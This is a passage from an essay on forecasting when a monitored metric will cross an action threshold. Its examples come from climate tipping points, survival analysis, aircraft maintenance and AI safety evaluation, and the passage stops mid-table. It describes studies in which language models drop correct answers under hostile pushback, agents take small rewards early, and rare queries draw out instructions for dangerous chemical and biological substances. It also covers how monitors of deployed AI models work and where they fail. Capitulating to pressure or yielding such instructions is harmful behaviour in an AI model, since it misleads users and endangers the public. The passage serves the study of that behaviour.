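The most prominent attempt to forecast a tipping date concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northward. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) fitted a fold model to a long record of sea-surface temperatures, which they used as a proxy for the circulation's strength. They concluded that a collapse was most likely around the middle of this century, with a corrected 95% interval of 2037 to 2109.

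Ben-Yami and colleagues replied that the uncertainties are too large to predict such a date. They applied three forecasting methods to 10,000 simulated series from a linear system that cannot tip, so any finite date was wrong. The series had a changing average and increasingly correlated noise. The method of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave a finite date for every series. A method that extrapolates autocorrelation did so for about three-quarters of them, and one designed for changing noise did so for about half.

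They also object to assuming that the outside pressure on the system will keep changing at its past rate. The logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration has risen roughly linearly since 1850, but it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario of rapid fossil-fuel growth. An operator makes a similar assumption when it extends a trend in user behavior past the next product change.

Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of curve in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used a quadratic model, which contains a tipping point whatever its parameters. Morr and colleagues replaced it with a cubic model, which can represent either a tipping point or a smooth decline. The cubic model fitted the record as well or better, and in its best fit the weakening continued smoothly, without a collapse. Its score on the BIC, a standard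 criterion for comparing models, was better by 5, which would give it odds of about 12 to 1 if the scores were used to weight the models for averaging.

They then generated artificial records from the fitted cubic model, which never tips, and applied the original method to them. The estimated tipping dates clustered around the middle of the 21st century, which matches the original forecast.

Even if the fold model is right, the interval was too narrow. It depends heavily on a penalty the original method places on one parameter. Without the penalty, the 95% interval becomes 2042–2834, or 2042–5108 with an improved version of the code. A Bayesian version with a weaker assumption about the same parameter gives 2055–2512. These changes move the early end by less than 20 years and the late end by centuries or millennia.

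None of this shows that the circulation is safe, and Morr and colleagues say explicitly that they don't dispute a possible collapse or a loss of stability. Researchers still disagree about the state of the circulation. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach opposing conclusions. But the critics have the better case about the date, because a method that finds a mid-century collapse in data from a system that never collapses can't support a mid-century date.

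An operator can run the same check on its own forecast by generating the last eight weekly values from the S-curve that levels off at 4% and fitting the other curves to them. The exponential predicts a crossing in 4.6 weeks and the straight line predicts one in 15, but the S-curve never crosses the threshold. If the operator can't rule out the S-curve on other grounds, it has little reason to be confident in a date from either fit.

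### Precursors during training

A developer can also look for warning signs during training. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) asks whether ordinary training statistics can predict lasting degradation on data unlike the training data. The paper is one of the few neural network studies that forecast a crossing time directly.

Monin trained small image networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Every training image had a colored pixel in the corner that gave away the answer. A network that learned to rely on the pixel did well on these images and badly on images without it. Monin defined degradation as a gap in accuracy between the two kinds of image that exceeded 5 percentage points and persisted for at least 81 of the next 90 training steps. This rule keeps a brief fluctuation from counting as a crossing, and an operator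 could use a similar rule in a formal trigger.

At each step, the predictor estimated whether lasting degradation would begin within the next 200 steps, without access to the clean images. Its inputs were the current values of nine quantities, such as the training loss, the size of the weight updates and the network's confidence, along with each quantity's average, variability and slope over the last 100 steps.

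The full predictor was right 74% of the time on new training runs, in a test set where half the cases came shortly before degradation. A predictor that used only the length of training so far was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. On two further batches of runs, the full predictor scored 72% and 71%.

Recent history mattered more than the current state. A predictor that used only current values was right 63% of the time, and it raised false warnings at 75–82% of the steps in runs that never degraded. The full predictor raised false warnings at about 3% of those steps. Operators might improve their monitors by using the recent average and slope of each signal as well as its latest value.

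The predictor's accuracy fell to 58% on another type of network. A version that used only the network's confidence and the spread of its output probabilities did better there, at 65%. One that used only weights and gradients scored 38%, worse than guessing, so signals from inside one model may be misleading when applied to another.

Monin calls the result a proof of principle. The networks were tiny, the shortcut was perfect, and the study left out runs that degraded too early to provide enough history. Monin also leaves open the question of how to turn the probabilities into an operational alarm. A company that rents a model couldn't use most of these signals because it doesn't see the training.

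### An arrival-time forecast for AI agents

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a system that tries to forecast a crossing time for deployed AI agents. The system combines 20 signals about a group of agents, such as response delays and repeated tool calls, into a health score from 0 to 100, and begins a controlled shutdown when the score falls below 50. Its ETA ("estimated time of arrival") module estimates when the score will reach 50 by extrapolating from the current score and its recent rate of change.

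The module also corrects for acceleration. If the score is falling faster and faster, it multiplies the estimate by a factor that depends on the acceleration. Liu doesn't give the formula for this factor, but elementary mechanics shows why some correction is needed. Suppose the score is 60 and falling by 2 points an hour. At a steady pace it reaches 50 in five hours. If the hourly fall itself grows by 1 point every hour, it gets there in 2.9 hours:

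10 = 2t + ½t²

The correction depends on acceleration, which is harder to estimate than speed. Eight compliance readings are usually too few to show whether the path bends at all. The agents' score updates at least once a minute and so provides far more data, but successive values are strongly related, and noise can still look like acceleration.

Liu reports 15 days of production use across six agent setups. The score never fell below 53.8, so it never crossed the threshold of 50, and Liu could not check a predicted crossing time. Liu instead tested forecasts of the score a few hours ahead. At eight hours, the best method had an average error of 1.228 points, compared with 1.229 for assuming no change. In the 88 cases where the score moved by at least 5 points, which matter most for a warning, the forecast was slightly worse than assuming no change (5.95 against 5.87).

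The method predicted a fall in every case, and the score did fall in 76.8% of them. Liu argues that the method's real value lies in predicting the direction of change, but a rule that always predicted a fall would have been right just as often.

The lowest score came during an outage on June 19, 2026. One agent setup scored 62.4 at 8:31 a.m. and 53.8 at 8:50. A straight line through those two readings reaches 50 at about 8:58. Instead, the score rose to 58.3 by 9:30 and was back to normal by 10:10, apparently because an outside service had recovered. In another setup, the score stayed low for three hours and people had to intervene.

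Liu also tested warnings based on individual signals instead of the total score. They caught all 18 simulated failures, sometimes 8 to 12 scoring cycles ahead, while the total score caught four. That is more promising, but Liu scripted the failures and has not yet measured how often the warnings would be false over months of use. The acceleration correction has not been tested at forecasting when a real system will cross its threshold.

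## What does survival analysis add?

A fitted line or curve extrapolates from the readings of a single deployment. A developer or large platform may run dozens of deployments, most of which have never reached the action threshold, and can use survival analysis to learn from all of them. The method needs only how long each deployment was monitored and whether it crossed the threshold in that time.

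Its basic quantity is the survival function,

S(t) = P(T > t)

which here is the chance that a deployment still hasn't crossed after t weeks. The hazard h(t) is the chance that it crosses in week t, given that it hasn't crossed before. Lasting t weeks means getting through each of them in turn, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a constant hazard of 3% a week, 69% of deployments would still be below the threshold after 12 weeks.

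### Ten deployments, four crossings

Suppose a developer follows ten deployments for 26 weeks. Four cross the threshold, in weeks 6, 10, 14 and 20. The developer replaces three others before they cross, in weeks 8, 16 and 18. The last three are still running below the threshold in week 26, so six of the ten cases are censored.

The Kaplan–Meier method counts each deployment for as long as it was under observation. At each crossing time, it multiplies the estimated probability that a deployment has not yet crossed the threshold by 1 − d/n, where d is the number that crossed at that time and n is the number under observation just before.

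| Week | Under observation | What happened | Multiply by | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | one crossed | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 8 | 9 | one replaced | – | 90.0% |
| 10 | 8 | one crossed | 7/8 | 78.8% |
| 14 | 7 | one crossed | 6/7 | 67.5% |
| 16 | 6 | one replaced | – | 67.5% |
| 18 | 5 | one replaced | – | 67.5% |
| 20 | 4 | one crossed | 3/4 | 50.6% |
| 26 | 3 | three still running | – | 50.6% |

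The estimated chance of crossing within 26 weeks is 49%, so the estimated median crossing time is after week 26. Averaging only the four deployments that crossed gives a crossing time of 12.5 weeks. This is too early because slower cases are more likely to be censored, as *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains.

Ten deployments are too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of the 50.6% is about 19 percentage points, and the single crossing in week 20 reduced the estimate by a quarter.

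The table also gives a forecast for a deployment already in service. If the deployment's metric is still below the threshold in week 12, the chance that it will cross within a six-week lead time is 1 − S(18)/S(12), or 14%. This forecast does not use the deployment's own readings, so it is the same for a metric at 1% as for one at 4.9%.

### Cox and accelerated-failure-time models

To compare kinds of deployment, an analyst needs a regression model. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part II*, introduce the two main families to cancer researchers. A Cox model multiplies the hazard:

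h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard of any shape, and x is a feature of the deployment, such as whether it uses an alias (x = 1) or a fixed, dated version (x = 0). The model assumes that the hazard ratio, exp(β), is the same in week 1 as in week 26.

An accelerated-failure-time (AFT) model stretches or shrinks time instead:

log T = μ + θx + σε

The factor exp(θ) multiplies every crossing time. If it is one-half, deployments on an alias reach each point on the survival curve in half the time. The analyst chooses the shape of the random term ε.

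Doubling the hazard has the same effect as halving the times if the hazard is constant, but not otherwise. Suppose the ten deployments above all used fixed versions. A hazard ratio of 2 would give alias deployments a 62% chance of lasting ten weeks (0.788 squared), while halving the times would give them a 51% chance, the same as the fixed versions' chance of lasting 20 weeks.

Neither assumption looks safe for an alias. It adds no risk in a quiet week and perhaps a great deal in the week of a release. A Cox model can handle this by letting x change over time, for instance by setting it to 1 only in release weeks. But because the model leaves h₀(t) free, it gives no forecast beyond the longest follow-up. An AFT model does, provided the chosen shape still holds out there. (The inverse Gaussian crossing time of a drifting metric is another possible shape.)

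A falling hazard is easy to misread with any of these models. Suppose half of a developer's deployments have a constant hazard of 10% a week and half have 1%. The pooled hazard starts at 5.5% and falls to 2.2% by week 21, although no deployment has become safer, because most of the risky ones have already crossed the threshold. Statisticians call such hidden differences between deployments frailty.

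There is an ongoing dispute of this kind about AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant hazard per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Later fits seemed to show the hazard falling as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the fitted curves can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curves. Running each task several times helps distinguish the two explanations, because the runs share the task's difficulty.

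Pooling may also explain part of the fall in hazard after the start of runs in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), because some of the models tested were much more prone to early failure than others. In 84,540 runs, agents built on eight models could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. They took the small reward at the start in about 6.2% of runs and at any step in 17.6%, which works out to a hazard of about 0.7% per later step.

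### When a model is replaced before it crosses

In the table, the developer replaced three deployments before they crossed the threshold. Such replacements are routine for AI models and raise the question of what the 49% means.

Replacement is a competing risk, an event that prevents the one of interest. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that statisticians read one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate as the probability in an "ideal world" where the other events don't exist. So 49% is the estimated chance of crossing within 26 weeks if nobody ever replaced a model. The chance that a deployment crosses *while in service* is the cumulative incidence:

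F(t) = sum over weeks u up to t of h(u) × P(neither crossed nor replaced before week u)

For the ten deployments it is 40%, simply four out of ten.

In medicine, the gap between one minus Kaplan–Meier and the cumulative incidence can be small. *Robotic vs. laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair in patients with chronic kidney disease* found that Kaplan–Meier estimates overstated the incidence of five complications by about 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of those patients died within 180 days. Companies replace AI models at a far higher rate, which can make the gap much larger. Suppose the crossing hazard is a steady 3% a week and new versions arrive at random, at an average of five a year, the rate for GPT-4o in ChatGPT. One minus Kaplan–Meier gives a 54% chance of crossing within 26 weeks, but the cumulative incidence, which accounts for replacement, is 23%.

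An operator can use the 23% to estimate how much harm to expect from the current version. Deciding whether to postpone the next release requires a figure closer to the 54%, because postponing removes the competing event. Neither figure applies to the next version, whose time to crossing is measured from its own deployment.

This assumes that replacement is unrelated to drift, which will often be false. If developers replace models because their metrics are rising, the censoring is informative, meaning that the replaced deployments differ in risk from those still running. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes the same problem with patients who move to another hospital because they respond poorly to a drug.

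Suppose a developer has 100 deployments in week 12, and none has crossed the threshold. The metric is rising in half of them. The developer replaces 40 of those 50, chosen at random.

| | Rising in week 12 | Flat in week 12 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would cross by week 26 if left alone | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Replaced in week 12 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Actually cross by week 26 | 8 | 5 | 13 |

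Kaplan–Meier estimates a 22% risk from the 13 crossings among the 60 deployments that stayed, about half the 45% that the developer would have faced without replacements. Simply counting crossings could mislead even more, because the replacements prevented many crossings among the rising deployments. An analyst would find 8 crossings among the 50 rising deployments and 5 among the 50 flat ones, and might conclude that a rising metric hardly matters.

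Kaplan–Meier overstates the risk instead if a developer moves its lowest-risk customers to the new version first, because the riskier ones remain. Hospital data on COVID-19 had this bias because recovered patients went home and left the records.

The usual correction is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. Each rising deployment had a one-in-five chance of staying, so each one that stayed counts five times. The weighted number of crossings is 8 × 5 + 5, or 45 out of 100, which is correct. *Informative Censoring* uses the same factor in a COVID-19 example, where 80 of 100 patients have gone home by day 30 and each of the remaining 20 counts as five patients.

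The weights are only as reliable as the records used to calculate them. *Dynamic risk assessment by landmark modeling*, which treats the start of a treatment as censoring, assumes that a patient's recorded measurements account for any link between treatment and outcome. A developer would therefore need to log the metric at each replacement and the reason for it. If an engineer replaced a model on a hunch that no reading reflects, the weights won't account for it. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence of competing risks untestable, since nobody sees when a patient who died of one cause would have died of another. The correction also fails if the developer replaces every deployment whose metric is rising, because no similar deployments remain to represent them.

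### Bringing the metric's history back in

Two methods combine a group's crossing times with each deployment's own readings. Landmarking is the simpler. The analyst picks a date, takes every deployment that hasn't crossed by then, and fits a survival model with the latest reading as a feature. At the week-12 landmark in the example, the weighted risk is 80% for a deployment with a rising metric and 10% for one with a flat metric. *A comparative study of methods for dynamic survival analysis* points out that traditional landmarking uses only the last measurement and so ignores the rest of the history. (Here "rising" already sums up several readings, which gets around that.)

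A joint model describes the metric's path and the event together. In a simple version,

mᵢ(t) = aᵢ + bᵢt

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) · exp(α · mᵢ(t))

Each deployment i has its own starting level and slope, and α measures how strongly the metric affects the hazard. The tutorial *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Markers and Time-to-Event Outcomes* uses such a model to update heart patients' predicted risk of a leaking valve after each new measurement of the aortic root.

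When the event is the metric crossing its threshold, the metric's path determines the timing, so the hazard equation adds little to the path models described earlier. A joint model is more useful when the metric only influences the event, such as a serious incident. Suppose the compliance rate is now 2%, the hazard of an incident at that rate is 1% a week, and the hazard doubles with each extra percentage point. If the rate is rising by 0.25 points a week, the chance of an incident within 12 weeks is 33%. If new readings lower the estimated slope to 0.10 points a week, that chance falls to 17%.

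A joint model can also treat replacement as the event, which lets it represent the developer's habit of replacing AI models whose metrics are rising, instead of assuming there is no such habit. Joint models require more computation and more assumptions. *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* mentions numerical integration, long running times and frequent failures to converge. With ten deployments and four crossings, landmarking is probably the most complex method the data could support, and there may not be enough data even for that.

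### How long does a model stick to a correct answer?

Researchers have applied survival methods to language models, but not yet to drift over calendar time. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long models kept giving a correct answer under pressure. After one of nine models answered a factual question correctly, it received up to eight hostile replies, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to expertise. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations with none by turn eight were censored. The dataset contained 36,951 turns.

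The main predictor was how much each user message differed in meaning from the one before. The paper's term for this is "semantic drift", but it is a change in the input, not in the model. Abrupt changes were associated with much higher risk, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. That ratio varied over the conversation, which violates the Cox model's assumption that it stays constant.

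AFT models did better than Cox models, mostly in calibration. The best AFT models correctly ranked pairs of conversations by failure time 87.4% of the time, against 86.1–86.8% for the Cox models. Their average squared error in predicted survival was about 0.18, against 0.34. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because the AFT models used summaries of whole conversations. One AFT model had an error of 0.000 in the last round, which is hard to believe unless the summaries contained information about how long the conversation had lasted.

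I'd be similarly wary of the finding that *accumulated* change protects a model.

A running total can only grow, so conversations that last longer have larger totals whether or not the changes protect them. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed sooner, after a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the changes being protective.

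Li and colleagues then built a monitor that computes 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), the chance of failure within two turns, and raises an alert when that chance is high. On 140 held-out conversations, it warned of 76% of the failures in advance, with a median lead of two turns, and raised a false alert in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. These rates imply that about 87% of the conversations with alerts went on to fail. But the test was deliberately hostile, and 88 of the 140 conversations failed. If only 5% of real conversations failed and the monitor's detection and false alert rates stayed the same, about one alert in six would be correct. The test was also retrospective, so nobody acted on the alerts.

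### How many samples until an unsafe one?

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many responses a model gives to one prompt before the first unsafe response. For a well-behaved model the number may be in the millions, so any practical test ends with most prompts censored. They give each prompt a lower bound on the number, which should hold for, say, 90% of prompts, instead of estimating the number.

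1. Train a model on one set of prompts to predict quantiles of the number. The predicted 10% quantile is a first guess at the bound.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, decide at random whether to sample it up to a predicted limit or not at all. The probabilities depend on the prompt and keep the total within a budget.
3. For each candidate quantile level, estimate how often an unsafe response comes before the predicted bound. Only prompts sampled at least that far count, each weighted by one over its chance of being sampled that far.
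4. Use the highest level at which the estimated miss rate, there and at every lower level, is at most 10%.

The weights work the same way as in the replacement example. Here, though, the researchers do the censoring themselves, so they know its probabilities exactly and don't have to worry about hidden reasons for it.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

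90% − √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n)

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. It holds for any model and however poor the predictions in step 1 are, though poor predictions give less informative bounds. With 20,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the guaranteed share is about 87% if γ is 1, but only 72% if γ is 10. That is why the method caps the weights.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions of sentences from a set of 99,442, and an automatic classifier marked the toxic ones. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget, while a simpler method of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

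The 90% is an average over all prompts, so an operator can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90% to hold for them. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, which a change in users would break. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) addresses such changes by updating the bounds as tasks arrive. It predicts how many steps an agent needs to *succeed*, and notes that counting every censored run as a miss makes the bounds too cautious, while ignoring unseen misses makes them too optimistic.

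### The worst query in a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues ask how bad the worst query will be once a model has received far more queries than anyone tested. They convert each test query's elicitation probability p (how often its responses show the behavior) to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises through the highest scores. That share is a survival function with score in place of time. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

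Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The method predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query should have a p of 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

The method was tested on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 test queries. Its forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

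A factor of ten is a wide margin for an action threshold, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. Measuring each p by repeated sampling also requires many model outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, so that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

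### From turns and queries to weeks

Li and colleagues measure time in turns, Davidov and colleagues in samples from one prompt, and Jones and colleagues in queries. The model itself doesn't change in any of the three studies. To convert these units into a calendar date, an operator needs to know how many relevant turns, samples or queries arrive each week.

The worst-query forecast can be converted directly from queries to time. If the operator has committed to act when some query works at least 10% of the time, the forecast in the example above puts the crossing at about 51,000 queries. At 10,000 queries a week, that is about five weeks away, so a fix that takes six weeks would be late even if work started now. The count must include only queries of the kind tested, which here are attempts to get the dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method to forecast how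 much longer a deployment can safely continue, but they didn't test it that way. They also didn't study changes in the queries, and attackers who learn what works would bring the crossing sooner than the traffic figures imply.

A compliance rate, by contrast, doesn't rise with traffic, because the harmful responses and the total grow together. But it can rise if conversations get longer. Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of producing the first harmful response, and the metric is the share of conversations that contain one. The metric is 3.0% at three turns per conversation, 4.9% at five, and 5.9% at six. If conversations grow from three turns by one turn a month, the metric will cross 5% shortly after the second month, even if the model doesn't change.

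That calculation assumes that the hazard measured in short conversations also applies in long ones, which may not hold. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the steps the short and long versions shared. The operator would do better to measure the hazard at the conversation lengths it expects. If the model is also drifting, the hazard per turn changes from week to week, so the operator has to forecast it separately and combine that forecast with the one for conversation length.

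## What has predictive maintenance learned about such forecasts?

Engineers have forecast crossing times for decades, with far more past failures to learn from than any AI developer has. In predictive maintenance, they monitor a machine's condition and schedule its repair for shortly before they expect it to fail. They track a health indicator, a number computed from sensor readings that changes as the machine wears, such as the vibration of a bearing or the length of a crack. The usual procedure has four steps:

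1. Choose a failure threshold for the indicator, often from the readings at which earlier units failed.
2. Model the indicator's path toward that threshold, for example with a Wiener process or a general path model, and update the model with this unit's own readings.
3. Calculate the distribution of the remaining useful life, the time left until the indicator reaches the threshold.
4. Schedule the repair once the chance of failure within the lead time is too high.

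Engineers also train machine-learning models on data from units that ran to failure, to predict remaining life directly from recent sensor readings. This requires no threshold or assumed degradation path, but it needs many complete histories.

### How much warning does a fault give?

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a United Airlines report for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes functional failures from potential failures. A functional failure means that a part can no longer do its job. A potential failure is a detectable sign that a functional failure is coming, such as a crack of a certain length. Engineers now call the time between the two the P–F interval.

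This interval limits how far apart inspections can be. In the worst case, the crack becomes detectable just after an inspection, and nobody sees it until the next one. If the lead time for a repair is L, then

time between inspections ≤ P–F interval − L

With a P–F interval of ten weeks and a lead time of six, engineers have to inspect at least every four weeks. Nowlan and Heap add that the P–F interval must be reasonably consistent. If it varies between seven and 20 weeks, engineers have to assume seven and inspect every week.

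Inspections can also become more frequent as damage grows. On one Boeing 747 engine, mechanics first checked a set of vanes for burn damage after 600 hours. Depending on what they found, they checked again after another 600, 200, 75 or 30 hours. The 30-hour limit applied only once, to get the aircraft home.

For an AI model, reaching the action threshold corresponds to the functional failure, and the first alarm corresponds to the potential failure. In the earlier example of a steadily rising compliance rate, the cautious CUSUM raised its alarm less than five weeks before the rate reached the threshold, but the fix takes six weeks. Checking the CUSUM more often won't help, because it already updates after every response. Grading 4,000 responses a week instead of 1,000 would move the alarm up to about week 5.3, leaving 6.7 weeks, which is just enough time for the fix.

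If a new release takes the metric straight past the threshold, there is no P–F interval, so the operator has to inspect the new version before releasing it.

### Why airlines gave up fixed overhaul schedules

Airlines used to overhaul most parts at a fixed age because they assumed older parts were more likely to fail. By the late 1950s this had become very expensive, and failure records were starting to contradict the assumption. Many parts did not become more likely to fail as they aged, so age limits could do little to reduce their failures.

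The maintenance publication Reliable summarizes Nowlan and Heap's results in *The Six Failure Patterns*. Of the types of item United had analyzed, 89% had no wear-out age. Another 5% became gradually more likely to fail, without a clear age at which wear-out began. Only 6% showed pronounced wear-out, including the 4% that followed the "bathtub" curve, with many early failures, then a long period with few, and a rise at the end.

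The percentages describe one airline's equipment, but other studies found similar results. Reliable cites a NASA summary of three studies, including this one, in which 77–92% of failures were random with respect to age. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* found that the time between overhauls was unrelated to reliability in most cases.

Even when an age limit prevents failures, it can cost more than it saves. Nowlan and Heap give the example of a turbine engine whose risk of failure rises gradually with age. Over a million operating hours, overhauling every engine that reaches 2,000 hours would cut failures from 552 to 416. But it would also send 302 working engines to the shop, so total shop visits would rise from 552 to 718. Counting only shop costs, the policy saves money if overhauling a working engine costs less than 45% as much as repairing a failed one.

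Airlines therefore replaced many scheduled overhauls with inspections of a part's condition. The first maintenance program for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled 339 items for overhaul, and the one for the later DC-10 scheduled seven. Once airlines stopped overhauling turbine engines on a schedule, they needed less than half as many spares to cover for engines in the shop. Nowlan and Heap report no loss of reliability, but they had helped develop the method, and the DC-10 was also a newer design.

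A failure that is equally likely at any age can still give warning. For example, a part may be as likely to crack in its first year as in its tenth, but always crack weeks before it breaks. An AI model's weights don't wear out with use, so time in service alone is a poor reason to replace the model. Replacement also carries a risk. An overhaul can cause early failures in a machine that was running well, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 similarly introduced a new problem into ChatGPT.

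### What do simulated engines show?

Much of the research on remaining useful life uses C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines. Each record gives 21 sensor readings and three operating settings for every cycle of use. The training records continue until the engine fails. The test records stop earlier, and the forecaster has to predict how many cycles each engine has left.

In two of the four subsets, engines switch between six operating conditions, which shift the sensor readings and can hide the wear. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (Adeel, 2026) tested ways to correct for this with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. On the subset that also has two kinds of fault, the typical error (root-mean-square) was 30.4 cycles when the recent history mixed all the conditions. It fell to 28.1 when the model also received the current condition as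 an input and compared each reading with earlier readings from the same condition. Rescaling each sensor within each condition gave 29.1, which was not clearly different from 28.1. An operator of an AI model could likewise compare this week's copyright requests with earlier ones, so that a change in the mix of requests doesn't look like drift.

Adeel also used NASA's own score, which penalizes late forecasts more than early ones. If e is the predicted remaining life minus the true one, in cycles, the penalty is

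exp(e/10) − 1 if the forecast is too late

exp(−e/13) − 1 if it is too early

Predicting failure 30 cycles later than it occurs adds about 19 points to the penalty, and predicting it 30 cycles too early adds about 9. On the subset with six conditions and one kind of fault, rescaling the sensor readings reduced the typical error from 29.2 to 28.2 cycles but raised the total penalty from 12,616 to 13,289.

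The increase came from forecasts that were too early. Like many researchers, Adeel capped predictions at 125 cycles because an engine far from failure shows few signs of wear. This cap is probably the main reason the early forecasts were penalized so heavily, since 57 of the 259 test engines in this subset had more than 125 cycles left. For an engine with 195 cycles left, even the best allowed forecast is 70 too low and adds a penalty of 217 points.

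The cap also makes published results hard to compare. Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, report an error of 12.8 cycles for XGBoost on the same subset, less than half of Adeel's. Much of the gap is probably because they cap the target remaining life, while Adeel scores against the uncapped values. *CruiseBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for engine forecasts, warns against combining results that use different caps.

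Errors were larger when researchers forecast a health indicator's path to a threshold. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* tracks two indicators, one for fuel flow and one for turbine cooling. Modeling the effect of the first on the second reduced the error from 50.9 to 40.2 cycles on 12 test engines. But the study took each test engine's failure threshold from that engine's final readings, which would not be available in advance. An AI operator has the advantage of setting the action threshold itself.

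### Do the forecasts work on real machines?

Hakyemez and Gökhan tested the same five types of model on the simulated engines in C-MAPSS and on 2,444 hard drives that had failed in the data centers of Backblaze, a storage company. For the engines, 59–76% of forecasts were within 20% of the true remaining life, depending on the model and subset, compared with only 22–24% for the drives. The best model's typical error on the drives was only about 16% smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

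The drive data also cannot be used to estimate the rate of false alarms, because the researchers left out every drive that had not failed. In a real data center, healthy drives greatly outnumber failing ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 drives will fail this month. A monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the healthy ones would flag about 580 drives, of which 80 would be about to fail. If the company replaced every flagged drive, it would replace roughly seven for each failure it prevented.

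Hakyemez and Gökhan argue that a better balance of early and late errors leads to fewer unexpected breakdowns. But they measured only forecast errors on past data, so the study can't show whether acting on the forecasts would have prevented failures or saved money. They also note that real operating data make up only about 24% of the data in recent research. The airline savings are better evidence about cost, but they came from inspecting parts instead of overhauling them on schedule, not from forecasting failure dates.

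### When a straight line beat more elaborate methods

Widjiantoro, Indriawati and colleagues (2026), in *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability*, simulated an electric motor fault in which damaged insulation lets neighboring turns of wire short-circuit in the stator, the motor's fixed part. Their health indicator is the share of turns affected, and they treat the motor as failed when that share reaches 12%.

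In the main test of crossing times, the damage accelerated slightly. The researchers made their forecasts at 6.5 seconds, and the true crossing came at 9.386 seconds.

| Method | Predicted crossing | Overestimate of remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the last 30 readings | 9.560 s | 6% |
| Holt smoothing, which updates a level and a trend | 9.581 s | 7% |
| Particle forecast, which simulates many paths | 9.735 s | 12% |
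| Bayesian model with an uncertain rate | 9.747 s | 13% |

All four forecasts were late because the methods assume that damage continues at a constant average rate. The straight line could still do well because the rate of damage rose by only 12% between the forecast and the crossing, which made the path almost straight. A line with exactly the right starting level and slope would have crossed at about 9.556 seconds.

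The ranking may be luck, since it comes from one simulated run. The Bayesian and particle methods estimated the rate from the last 12 changes in the indicator. The average of those changes depends only on the first and last readings, which were 0.6 seconds apart. Error in those two readings makes the estimated rate uncertain by roughly 6%. The straight-line fit used 30 readings and was less sensitive to any one of them.

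A straight-line forecast is much worse when the path bends sharply. For the compliance rate that doubles every four weeks, a line with the correct current slope predicts the crossing at 8.7 weeks instead of 5.3, an overestimate of 64%. In a separate test, Widjiantoro and colleagues added a sudden jump in damage, which was the hardest case for all the methods.

### How should crossing forecasts be scored?

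Suppose a compliance rate crosses 5% in week 12, and the operator had made five forecasts along the way.

| Forecast made in | Weeks left | Weeks predicted | Within 1.5 weeks? | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 10 | 16 | no | no |
| Week 4 | 8 | 11 | no | no |
| Week 6 | 6 | 7 | yes | yes |
| Week 8 | 4 | 5 | yes | no |
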